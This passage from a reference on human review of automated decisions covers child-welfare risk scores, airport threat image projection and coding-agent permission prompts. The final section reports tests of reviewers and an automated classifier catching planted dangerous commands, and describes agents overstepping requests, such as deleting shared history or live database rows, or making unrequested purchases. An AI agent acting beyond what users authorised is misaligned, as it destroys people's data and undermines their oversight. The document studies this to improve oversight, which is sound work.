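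The researchers then looked at hospital records from across the state. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries (roughly 132 per 1,000 children, compared with 166). If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), so this result alone is only suggestive. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but not how to combine them, which weakens the evidence a little. They found no clear change in how often people reported the children again or how often the county removed them from home.

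The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They didn't investigate more families, or investigate high-scoring children more often. When teams had the score, investigators were more likely to find an injury on the children they visited (about 11% instead of 6%), and the children teams decided not to investigate came to less harm later.

The score probably saved the teams some work by summarising the family's history, which left them more attention for what had changed and who was looking after the child. When teams had the score, they mentioned these subjects slightly more often in their notes. The benefit was also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

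The agency had deliberately kept the current allegation out of the model. Grimon and Mills think this may have helped because workers knew exactly what information they could add. A model that also used the allegation might predict better on its own, but workers would find it harder to know when they had grounds to disagree.

The trial also bears on Allegheny's mandatory label. Among Colorado children who scored 20 but whom teams didn't investigate, later harm was about 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score and about 0.1 above when they could. Grimon and Mills conclude that once teams could see the score, forcing them to investigate every high-scoring child would have added little. But this comparison involves few children, and the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.070).

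The trial tested the effect of giving people a score, which is different from having a person review an automated decision. Legal constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have done. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, they found no sign that it would have done better than the teams with the score. They estimate that it would have led to considerably more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children. Unlike the Allegheny simulation, their simulation kept the total number of investigations the same.

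Racial disparities in the trial itself are harder to assess because only about 170 Black children were in it. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were far more likely to investigate Black children than others, while teams with the tool investigated both groups at about the same rate. The researchers also estimate that the tool roughly halved disparities in harm, but none of those reductions is statistically significant.

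### Independent information helps, but doesn't guarantee good review

In both places, the reviewers had information that the model lacked and the authority to act on it. According to former employees, Cigna's medical directors had the authority but not the information. The Polish clerks also had authority, but they had reason to fear using it.

A second source of information is most useful when it doesn't share the model's mistakes. Allegheny's staff could correct for the fault because it affected the software's queries but not the records. If the records had been wrong, staff who looked them up would have seen the same wrong information the model used, and only the call could have corrected it. Records can also reflect bias. If officials investigated a family too readily in the past, a screener can't discover that by counting the investigations.

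Even good information and full authority may not be enough. The Greek teachers in the marking experiment had both, yet still corrected too little. Allegheny's staff had other advantages, including experience of working without a score and some time to make each decision. Kawakami and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or six to seven minutes each on average, although the supervisors were also explaining their thinking aloud.

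Reviewers may also have a stock reason for rejecting any score. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and seldom changed their decisions to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and didn't take the context into account. These are fair criticisms of such tools, but caseworkers can make them just as easily whether the score is right or wrong.

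### The dispute over the tool

Critics of the Allegheny tool say that it is inaccurate, learns from biased records and doesn't predict abuse itself. The last objection seems right about the first two versions. Officials and courts decide which children enter foster care, so a model trained to predict foster care placement learns which children the system has removed as well as which were in danger. The records also contain more about people who use public services than about those who can pay for private ones. The second version stopped using welfare benefits data, which removed one source of this problem, but it kept other public records.

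The political scientist Virginia Eubanks and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform also fear that the county may one day let the tool decide by itself, perhaps to save money. The county replies that it never uses the tool this way, and Cheng and colleagues found that workers weren't following it blindly. This addresses concerns about how the county uses the tool now better than fears about how it might use it later. The simulation suggests that Black families would have the most to lose if the county let the tool decide by itself.

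The county also points to an ethical review that found the tool appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. Evidence from actual use is more mixed. According to Cheng and colleagues, the Stanford evaluation that the county commissioned found that accuracy improved for children the county investigated but may have fallen slightly for those it didn't. The evaluation also found that the racial gap in investigations narrowed, but the racial gap in accuracy may have widened.

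The tool still appears to be in use. In October 2026 the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, said the tool was meant to "support, not replace, professional judgment". The page described the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". An older version called it the likelihood of future involvement in child welfare, a different outcome. The new page doesn't explain whether the county changed the model or only the description. If the model still predicts foster care, the word "harm" is misleading, and a screener who takes it at face value may be too reluctant to overrule a high score.

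*The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an article from an advocacy group opposed to such tools, reports that federal officials have been examining since 2022 whether the tool discriminates against disabled people and have published no findings. It also describes a new $6 million federal programme that will pay up to ten state, territorial or tribal agencies to try predictive analytics in child welfare, including during hotline calls.

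## Airport baggage screening: testing reviewers with planted threats

Airport baggage screening makes more thorough use of planted test cases than any other job in this reference. Airports show security officers, known as screeners, X-ray images of weapons and bombs that aren't in the bag, and count how many the screeners find. In Allegheny County, by contrast, researchers could study how staff handled wrong scores only because the software broke.

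Baggage screening resembles human review of AI decisions because screeners look for a rare problem in a long run of harmless cases, though an ordinary X-ray image involves no AI decision. Some airports also use software that searches the image for explosives, and there the screener reviews the software's output.

### How threat image projection works

The method is called threat image projection, or TIP. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how it works at a hand-luggage checkpoint.

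The TIP system has a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other banned objects. It sometimes inserts one of these images at a random position in the X-ray of a passenger's bag, without warning the screener. If she suspects a banned object, she presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, she examines the X-ray again with the planted object removed. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. If she doesn't press the button when there is a planted object, the system counts a miss and shows her the object.

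The test ends within moments, so it does not harm the passenger. To copy TIP, a child-abuse hotline would need invented families and a way to withdraw each case before anyone acted on it.

Another version of TIP shows a complete pre-recorded image of a bag with a weapon inside. Staff can check these images for realism beforehand, but the method works only if the screener can't see the real bags going into the machine.

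Airports typically plant threats in 1% to 4% of bags. This lets them measure each screener's detection rate and gives screeners regular practice at finding objects they would otherwise almost never see.

### How airports use the scores

EU rules make the scores part of a screener's training and certification. The version published by the European Commission (2023) requires each X-ray screener to be evaluated every six months, with the results given to the screener and used to plan further training. Screeners must renew their certification at least every three years. Those who fail to renew within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, lose their authorisation to screen.

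TIP can also replace classroom training if the library has at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different objects and the screener spends at least a third of her working hours on the equipment. Otherwise she needs at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. Trainers may build those sessions around recently captured threats and the planted images that screeners miss most often. This gives trainers a kind of feedback that was missing at Cigna and in the Polish job centres, but it doesn't reach the people who maintain the detection software.

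Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that at many airports, screeners whose scores fall below a minimum must take remedial training and pass an image test before they return to the X-ray machine. Some airports also tie rewards or penalties to the scores, according to Buser and colleagues.

The 2001 law that created the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires annual evaluations of screeners and separate operational tests. The TSA's *Threat Image Projection*, a web page archived in 2009, describes daily use of TIP to evaluate individual officers and shape their training.

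Cigna's monthly spreadsheet measured speed, but a TIP report shows screeners how many threats they found, which is much closer to the purpose of their job.

### The prevalence effect

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it is a major reason to use TIP.

In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and decided much faster that an image contained no tool. In 2007 Wolfe's group repeated the experiment with realistic X-rays of bags. People missed 20% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 46% when 2% did.

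The participants in these experiments weren't professionals, so Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested new TSA officers and found that they missed rare targets too. The officers searched five sets of images, as Hopkin explains in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Banned objects were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The officers did better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice may explain part of that improvement. These officers had little experience, but experience doesn't seem to prevent these misses. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) reports that security professionals fail to detect fake IDs when fakes are rare.

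One explanation is that people become more reluctant to report a target. They also give up sooner and look at fewer of the objects in the image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of the research. In some experiments, part of the problem is the repeated keypress. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep pressing the "nothing here" key can start pressing it before they have finished looking.

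Some obvious remedies don't work well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce the effect. Having two people search together didn't help, nor did forcing people to slow down. Adding frequent targets of one sort didn't help people find rare targets of another, which suggests that planting many guns may do little to help screeners find an unfamiliar bomb. The only remedy that worked was an occasional burst of images in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right, but it also led to more false alarms.

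### What rarity does to the review of an accurate system

When people review a mostly accurate AI system, its errors are the rare targets. If the prevalence effect applies here too, reviewers will miss a larger share of those errors as the system improves.

In the opening section's example, Team B kept its old habits after the system improved, and its review raised the number of errors in 10,000 decisions from 50 to 82. Suppose instead that the team becomes more reluctant to object, as people in the experiments did, and catches 30% of the errors rather than 60%. If it can still tell wrong outputs from correct ones as well as before, the standard signal-detection model implies that it will overturn only about five correct decisions. That leaves about 40 errors (35 missed and five introduced), compared with 50 without review.

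Some of the prevalence effect is a sensible adjustment, because a suspicion is more likely to be unfounded when errors are rare. But the adjusted team misses 35 of the 50 errors, which is acceptable only if overturning a correct decision is about as bad as letting a wrong one through. In baggage screening, letting a wrong one through is far worse, because an unnecessary search takes a few minutes and a missed bomb could destroy an aircraft. People who stop looking too early also become worse at telling correct decisions from wrong ones, which doesn't help however the two kinds of mistake are weighed.

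Planted cases counteract the effect by making errors less rare. The detection rate measured with them therefore applies to reviewers who are working with planted cases. An organisation that tests its reviewers for a month, gets a good result and then stops testing should expect them to do worse afterwards.

### Reviewing the alarms of explosives-detection software

Explosives-detection equipment analyses the X-ray data, and EU rules require it to sound an alarm in three situations: when it detects explosive material, when something in the bag prevents it from detecting any, and when the contents are too dense to analyse. In the last two, it effectively passes the bag to a person, which is the least demanding kind of review that Gaube and colleagues describe. Telling real threats from harmless bags that set off the alarm is harder, and screeners already had to do this with older machines such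 as the CTX 5000.

An invented example shows why that decision matters. Suppose 100 of a million bags contain explosives, far more than any airport would see. The software raises an alarm for 90 of those 100 and for 10% of the harmless bags. Screeners look at the image for each alarm and send the bag for a hand search only if they find it suspicious. They send 80% of the bags with explosives that raised an alarm, and 10% of the false alarms. Assume that a hand search always finds the explosives.

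| Policy | Explosives found | Harmless bags searched |
|---|---|---|
| Search every bag that sets off an alarm | 90 | about 100,000 |
| Search only the bags that screeners find suspicious | 72 | about 10,000 |

In this example, human review spares passengers about 90,000 searches but lets through 18 bombs that the software had detected. The software produces more than a thousand false alarms for every real alarm, so screeners would work in the conditions that produce the prevalence effect. Their accuracy might fall below 80% after a morning of clearing false alarms.

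The table leaves out what screeners could add by examining bags that set off no alarm. They might find some of the ten bombs the software missed, and they can also look for guns and knives.

Ordinary TIP scores don't measure how well screeners handle alarms. The machines that Buser and colleagues studied had no automated explosives detection, so their results can't show whether a screener would wrongly clear a real alarm. To test that, an airport would have to plant explosives that set off the alarm among the false alarms. It would also have to plant explosives that don't set it off, to test whether screeners catch what the system misses. Reviewers of any AI system that flags some cases and passes others can make the same two mistakes, dismissing a correct flag or trusting the system when it wrongly passes a case, and each needs its own test cases.

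### How many planted cases are enough

A detection rate from a small number of tests can be badly misleading. If a screener finds a share p of n planted objects, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a screener who finds 80%, this gives the following margins.

| Planted cases | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±14 |
| 100 | ±8 |
| 345 | ±4 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 |

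The third row is the average number of planted objects that screeners in Buser and colleagues' study saw in six months. An airport needs four times as many tests to halve the margin. The formula is unreliable near 100%. It gives a margin of zero for a screener who finds 30 out of 30, but someone who misses nearly one threat in ten on average could get that score by luck.

Suppose an airport retrains every screener who scores below 75%. Among screeners whose true detection rate is 80%, about 24% would score below 75% by chance after 30 tests, and about 9% would after 100 tests.

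Buser and colleagues analyzed nearly 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019 to measure how reliable the screeners' scores were. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance, so a reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation is real. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score affects someone's job.

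They calculated reliability by splitting each screener's tests at random into two groups and checking how well the two sets of scores agreed. It rose with the number of tests as a standard formula predicts:

new reliability = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the current reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. About 100 tests were enough for a reliability of 0.7 while the average score stayed below 90%. Over the whole period, reaching 0.8 took 214 tests on average and reaching 0.9 took 481.

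Scores rose over the four years, which made it harder to tell screeners apart. In the last six months, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 tests, and 82% of screeners had taken fewer. Each score had become more precise, but so many screeners were near the top that small chance differences could change their ranking.

Other organisations could run enough tests, but it might take months. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day, 3% of them planted, would need over three months to complete 100 tests. An organisation that only wants to know whether review works at all can pool results across reviewers. Thirty reviewers with 30 tests each would give a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points for the group, or somewhat more if their abilities differ widely. At the 1.2 seconds per claim that ProPublica reported, a Cigna doctor would have reviewed 100 planted claims in two minutes, so testing there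 would have taken little time.

### How a planted-test programme can mislead

Screeners can recognize some planted images as fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images from their own airport, and the screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene. For example, an object might cut through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65% of the images with an object planted among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with one planted in a bag.

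The average TIP score at that airport was 88%. If screeners had found every unrealistic image, they would have found about 82% of the rest (0.54 ÷ 0.66), so the flaws would have inflated the score by six points. A greater danger, which Riz à Porta and colleagues also raise, is that screeners may learn to look for flaws in the image rather than for weapons, which would raise their scores while making passengers less safe.

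Screeners can also become familiar with the images in the library. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study had about 1,000 images for each of its two types of machine, showing each object from four angles. It replaced at least 10% of the images every year. At the average rate of testing, a screener would have seen each object between one and three times a year, depending on how many objects the two libraries had in common. That doesn't seem often enough to explain the whole rise in scores, but Buser and colleagues couldn't separate familiarity from real improvement.

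TIP of this kind measures hits but not false alarms. A screener could raise her score by pressing the button for any bag that looked slightly odd, and the only visible effect would be longer queues. The system counts the ordinary bags a screener rejects, but Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate from that count because many of those bags do break a rule, such as the limit on liquids. Airports that show screeners complete pre-recorded bags can measure the rate by including some harmless ones.

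Rewards and penalties make these problems worse, since they give screeners a reason to care more about their score than about the bag. The message that tells screeners whether an object was planted can also mislead them. Someone who has only ever found planted weapons may conclude that a bag is safe when the system reports that there was no test, even though this means the suspicious object, whatever it is, is really in the bag.

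Even well-designed tests may help less than putting the same effort into something else. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding planted cases to a breast-screening task didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

### Covert tests

The main check on TIP is the covert test, in which someone tries to carry a real banned object through the checkpoint. Because the object is real, screeners can't recognise it by a badly merged edge, as they might with an image TIP has inserted into a scan.

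The best-known results are from the United States. In 2015, undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security reportedly got weapons and mock explosives past security in 67 of 70 attempts. Another round of tests in 2017 reportedly had a failure rate of around 80%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners.

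A covert test can also involve body scanners and pat-downs, and its result depends heavily on how well the tester hides the object, so these figures don't show that X-ray screeners miss 95% of bombs. Buser and colleagues compared TIP scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests in which the object was in a bag. Screeners found 79% of the objects overall. Their model implies a detection rate of about 82% in the simplest tests, 61% in harder ones and 35% in the hardest, with the other factors at their baseline values. A government could therefore get a high or low detection rate by choosing easier or harder tests.

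The same study found that TIP scores predict performance with real objects. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% detection rate to roughly 85%. However, TIP scores were higher than covert-test results, so a TIP score of 90% doesn't mean a screener will catch 90% of real weapons. This evidence comes from one airport, and an earlier study found a link between the two measures in one dataset but not in another.

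Covert tests can't replace TIP, because airports can't run enough of them. Screeners in this study had about 2.5 covert tests each over four years, far too few to judge an individual. An airport can use TIP to compare screeners and follow them over time, and use covert tests to check whether TIP scores overstate screeners' performance. Buser and colleagues also recommend checking images for flaws and replacing the easiest ones when the average score approaches 90%.

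An insurer or a bank could similarly combine the two methods by frequently giving its reviewers planted cases and occasionally having outsiders submit realistic test applications through the normal route.

### Recent changes to screening

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) changed how screeners qualify from 1 January 2026. They must now pass a knowledge test as well as an image test. The image test must include pictures of varying difficulty and every relevant category of banned object. An outside institute that certifies screeners must be fully independent of the companies that employ them and the instructors who train them. National authorities may still let an instructor run the practical test, but they must approve its content and evaluate the results themselves.

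The new rules may also make everyday performance less important. X-ray screeners previously needed an evaluation of their performance at work to renew their certification, but an authority can now accept a practical test instead. This looks like a step backwards wherever authorities choose the test, because someone who does well on it may do worse in the third hour of an ordinary shift, when targets are rare and nobody seems to be watching. The six-monthly evaluations reduce the risk.

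Airports are also replacing their equipment. The TSA has ordered 938 computed tomography scanners for hand luggage from Analogic. These produce a three-dimensional image that the screener can rotate, and software helps detect banned objects. Airports that make this change will need planted threats that look right from every angle, and they shouldn't assume that a screener's score on flat images will be the same on three-dimensional ones.

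## Coding agents: what people catch when they approve each command

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a test of human reviewers similar to the airport tests that use planted threats. A research firm planted one dangerous command in the work of each of 1,053 people supervising an AI programmer, and about one in seven people rejected it. A week later, Anthropic changed the default for many of its customers so that an automated classifier reviewed commands instead of the user.

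### How a permission prompt works

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out programming tasks by itself. If a developer types "fix the login page", the agent reads and edits the project's files, runs tests and enters commands on the developer's computer. Anthropic's coding agent is Claude Code.

Some commands can do harm that never shows in the finished code, such as deleting data or exposing secrets (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, by default, Claude Code used to stop before every file edit and shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). It showed the developer the command in a permission prompt and waited for them to approve or reject it.

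A developer facing a prompt has causal power, because a rejected command doesn't run. Epistemic access is less certain. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the file happens to contain. The researchers examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt hadn't told them enough. (Some reports involved both.)

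### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting, and users rejected 39% of those plans. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands without reading them.

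That may be true, but the approval rate can't prove it. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Someone who approved 97% would reject 30 of every 1,000, and at least 29 of those would be harmless.

The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, because developers have more reasons to reject a plan than a routine command. They may reject a plan because it is clumsy, leaves something out or isn't what they had in mind. Even a careful reader will seldom find a reason to reject a request to run the tests.

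Users' settings are better evidence. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. These users had decided that reading the prompts wasn't worth their time.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. Just under half said they read the prompts carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher.

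Of the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% approved actions without close review, against 43% of those who hadn't. The link remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts without reading them. This casts doubt on rules like the AI Act's, which ask that reviewers be aware of automation bias.

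### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired the 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

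The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that they rejected. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
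| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With so many testers, the margin of error on each detection rate is only about two percentage points.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. They caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their chance of noticing a command had been unrelated to whether the classifier caught it, so the testers and the classifier seem to have had trouble with some of the same commands. A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

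Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because there are so many prompts. The prevalence effect would also predict low detection when nearly every prompt is harmless. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

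Fatigue can't be the main explanation, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Giving developers more breaks or somewhat fewer prompts would probably not solve most of the problem.

### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's "auto mode" replaces the prompts. Actions that only read files go ahead without a check. Edits inside the project folder do too, because the developer can undo them with version control. Most other actions go to the classifier, a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

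The classifier makes a quick first pass and then reasons more carefully about whatever that pass flagged. In March, Anthropic published error rates for both steps. It measured how often the classifier wrongly blocked actions, using 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and how often it missed overreach, using 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
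|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

In 10,000 harmless actions, the second pass cuts wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. A wrongful block usually does little harm, because the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer about each action.

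Anthropic drew some of the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had rejected an action. Inside the company, at least, a rejection could therefore protect one project and also provide feedback by helping to test the classifier.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on three of Anthropic's plans on 14 August. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

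### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells the product that did best in the experiment, and it benefits if customers can leave agents running for longer. It says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the experiment closely, though the design was reasonable and the gap in results is very large.

The testers had no files of their own to lose, and may have cared mainly about finishing the job. A developer whose company's customer database is at stake might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. Even if real developers caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would catch only about 41% of them, less than half the classifier's rate.

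A more serious omission is that the August post gives no false-override rate for either the testers or the classifier. Someone who rejected 13.6% of all commands at random would also catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Figures from elsewhere allow a rough estimate. Real users reject 3% of prompts, nearly all of them presumably harmless, and the March version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Combined with the detection rates from the experiment, these figures give a d′ of about 0.8 for the testers and 3.9 for the classifier. (In the opening section's example, the poor Team A had 0.92 and the good Team B 2.75.) These estimates combine different people, tasks and versions of the software, but the classifier's lead is so large that even considerable errors in them would not erase it.

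Planted commands may also be easier for a classifier to catch than real mistakes. An agent that oversteps is usually trying to solve the user's problem, so its actions can look sensible. This may be why the classifier missed 17% of the real cases but 11% of the planted ones. There were only 52 real cases, however, so the 17% has a margin of error of about ten points. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test using deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than the 17% Anthropic reported.

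In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's shared history. A developer who reads the approval prompt knows what they meant. Like the Allegheny screeners listening to a caller, they have information that the software lacks, but they can use it only if they are paying attention.

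### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. An AI model graded how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

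This comparison is observational, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer tasks or better-protected machines. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If an attempt that the classifier blocked could still get a session flagged, the auto mode group would contain more sessions in which nothing bad happened, which alone would lower its percentage.

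About half of users had rules that let commands through without a prompt, so "manual approval" doesn't mean that a person approved every harmful command. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so some of its advantage may come from checking commands that nobody had been checking, rather than from judging them better than a person would.

### Is there independent evidence?

Nobody appears to have repeated the tester experiment. The developer and blogger Simon Willison, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), finds its main conclusion easy to believe and agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

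The closest independent experiment, Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), used everyday tasks rather than programming. Yan recruited 113 Americans from outside the software industry, and each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the participant had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

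Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and refused about 6% of the actions that the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because overreach was common, the session was short, and each prompt described the action in plain language. Some of the overreach was fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly nine in ten participants allowed. The experiment is consistent with Anthropic's result, but it suggests that people's poor performance depends a good deal on what the prompts say and how many there are.

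### Code review when output doubles

Developers usually check agents' work a second time through a pull request, in which colleagues review a change before it is merged into the shared code. This review can catch bad code, but it comes too late to stop a command from deleting something. It also takes people's time, and agents have greatly increased the amount of code to review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among developers active for at least three months, average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. The researchers attribute only part of this increase to AI, and their main estimate is that AI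 raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
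| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment. People were not reviewing less in total, but there was far more code to review. Multiplying the growth in the unreviewed share by the growth in volume suggests that the number of pull requests with no human review rose roughly ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 ÷ 0.11).

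The company's usual measures hardly changed, giving little sign that more bad code was getting through. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers who merged AI-written changes weren't disproportionately busy with bug fixes in the following two weeks.

The merge rate is a poor measure of review quality, because careless reviewers approve more. Reverts and fixes are better measures, since they come from faults that somebody found later. But they don't capture security holes that nobody has noticed, or code that works today but will be hard to change next year. He et al. conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but that slower damage remains possible.

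The figures may have stayed stable because the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because the human reviewers never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. The company could find out which by planting known faults in a sample of changes and counting how many each kind of reviewer catches.

Other data suggest that human review is also declining outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds fewer human comments per line of code, including on changes with no sign of AI use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no outside review or comment.

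However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from people. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes also drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Reviewers may give AI-written code extra attention when they look at it but have less time to look at code overall.

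### Plans and irreversible actions

If people can't review every command well, they could focus on fewer, more important decisions. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands in a session, and two of them can't be undone. A developer who spends three seconds on each prompt uses ten minutes. In the same time, they could spend five minutes on each of the two commands that can't be undone.

Developers seem to want something like this. Wu and colleagues found that 65% wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted agents to check when instructions were ambiguous. Developers stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%), while only 34% named a risky command as a reason. A plan lets a developer correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, and the 39% rejection rate suggests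 that people engage with plans.

Nobody has measured how many dangerous plans people catch. Counting rejected plans wouldn't show this, because people may reject a plan merely for being inelegant. Reviewing the plan also can't replace checking what the agent does, because a sound plan can lead to a bad command. For example, a developer might approve a plan to "clean up old branches", expecting the agent to delete local copies of unfinished work, and the agent might then delete the shared copies.

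Prompts for irreversible actions could provide that check, but making prompts rarer may not be enough. In a second group in Yan's experiment, a model handled eight of the 18 actions itself and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that overstepped. Participants still approved 46% of the overreach. A third group set standing rules in advance and blocked even less overreach than the people who were asked about every action. They mostly told the assistant to ask each time, then approved two-thirds of the overreach it asked about. Yan didn't assign everyone in this group at random, so its result is less certain.

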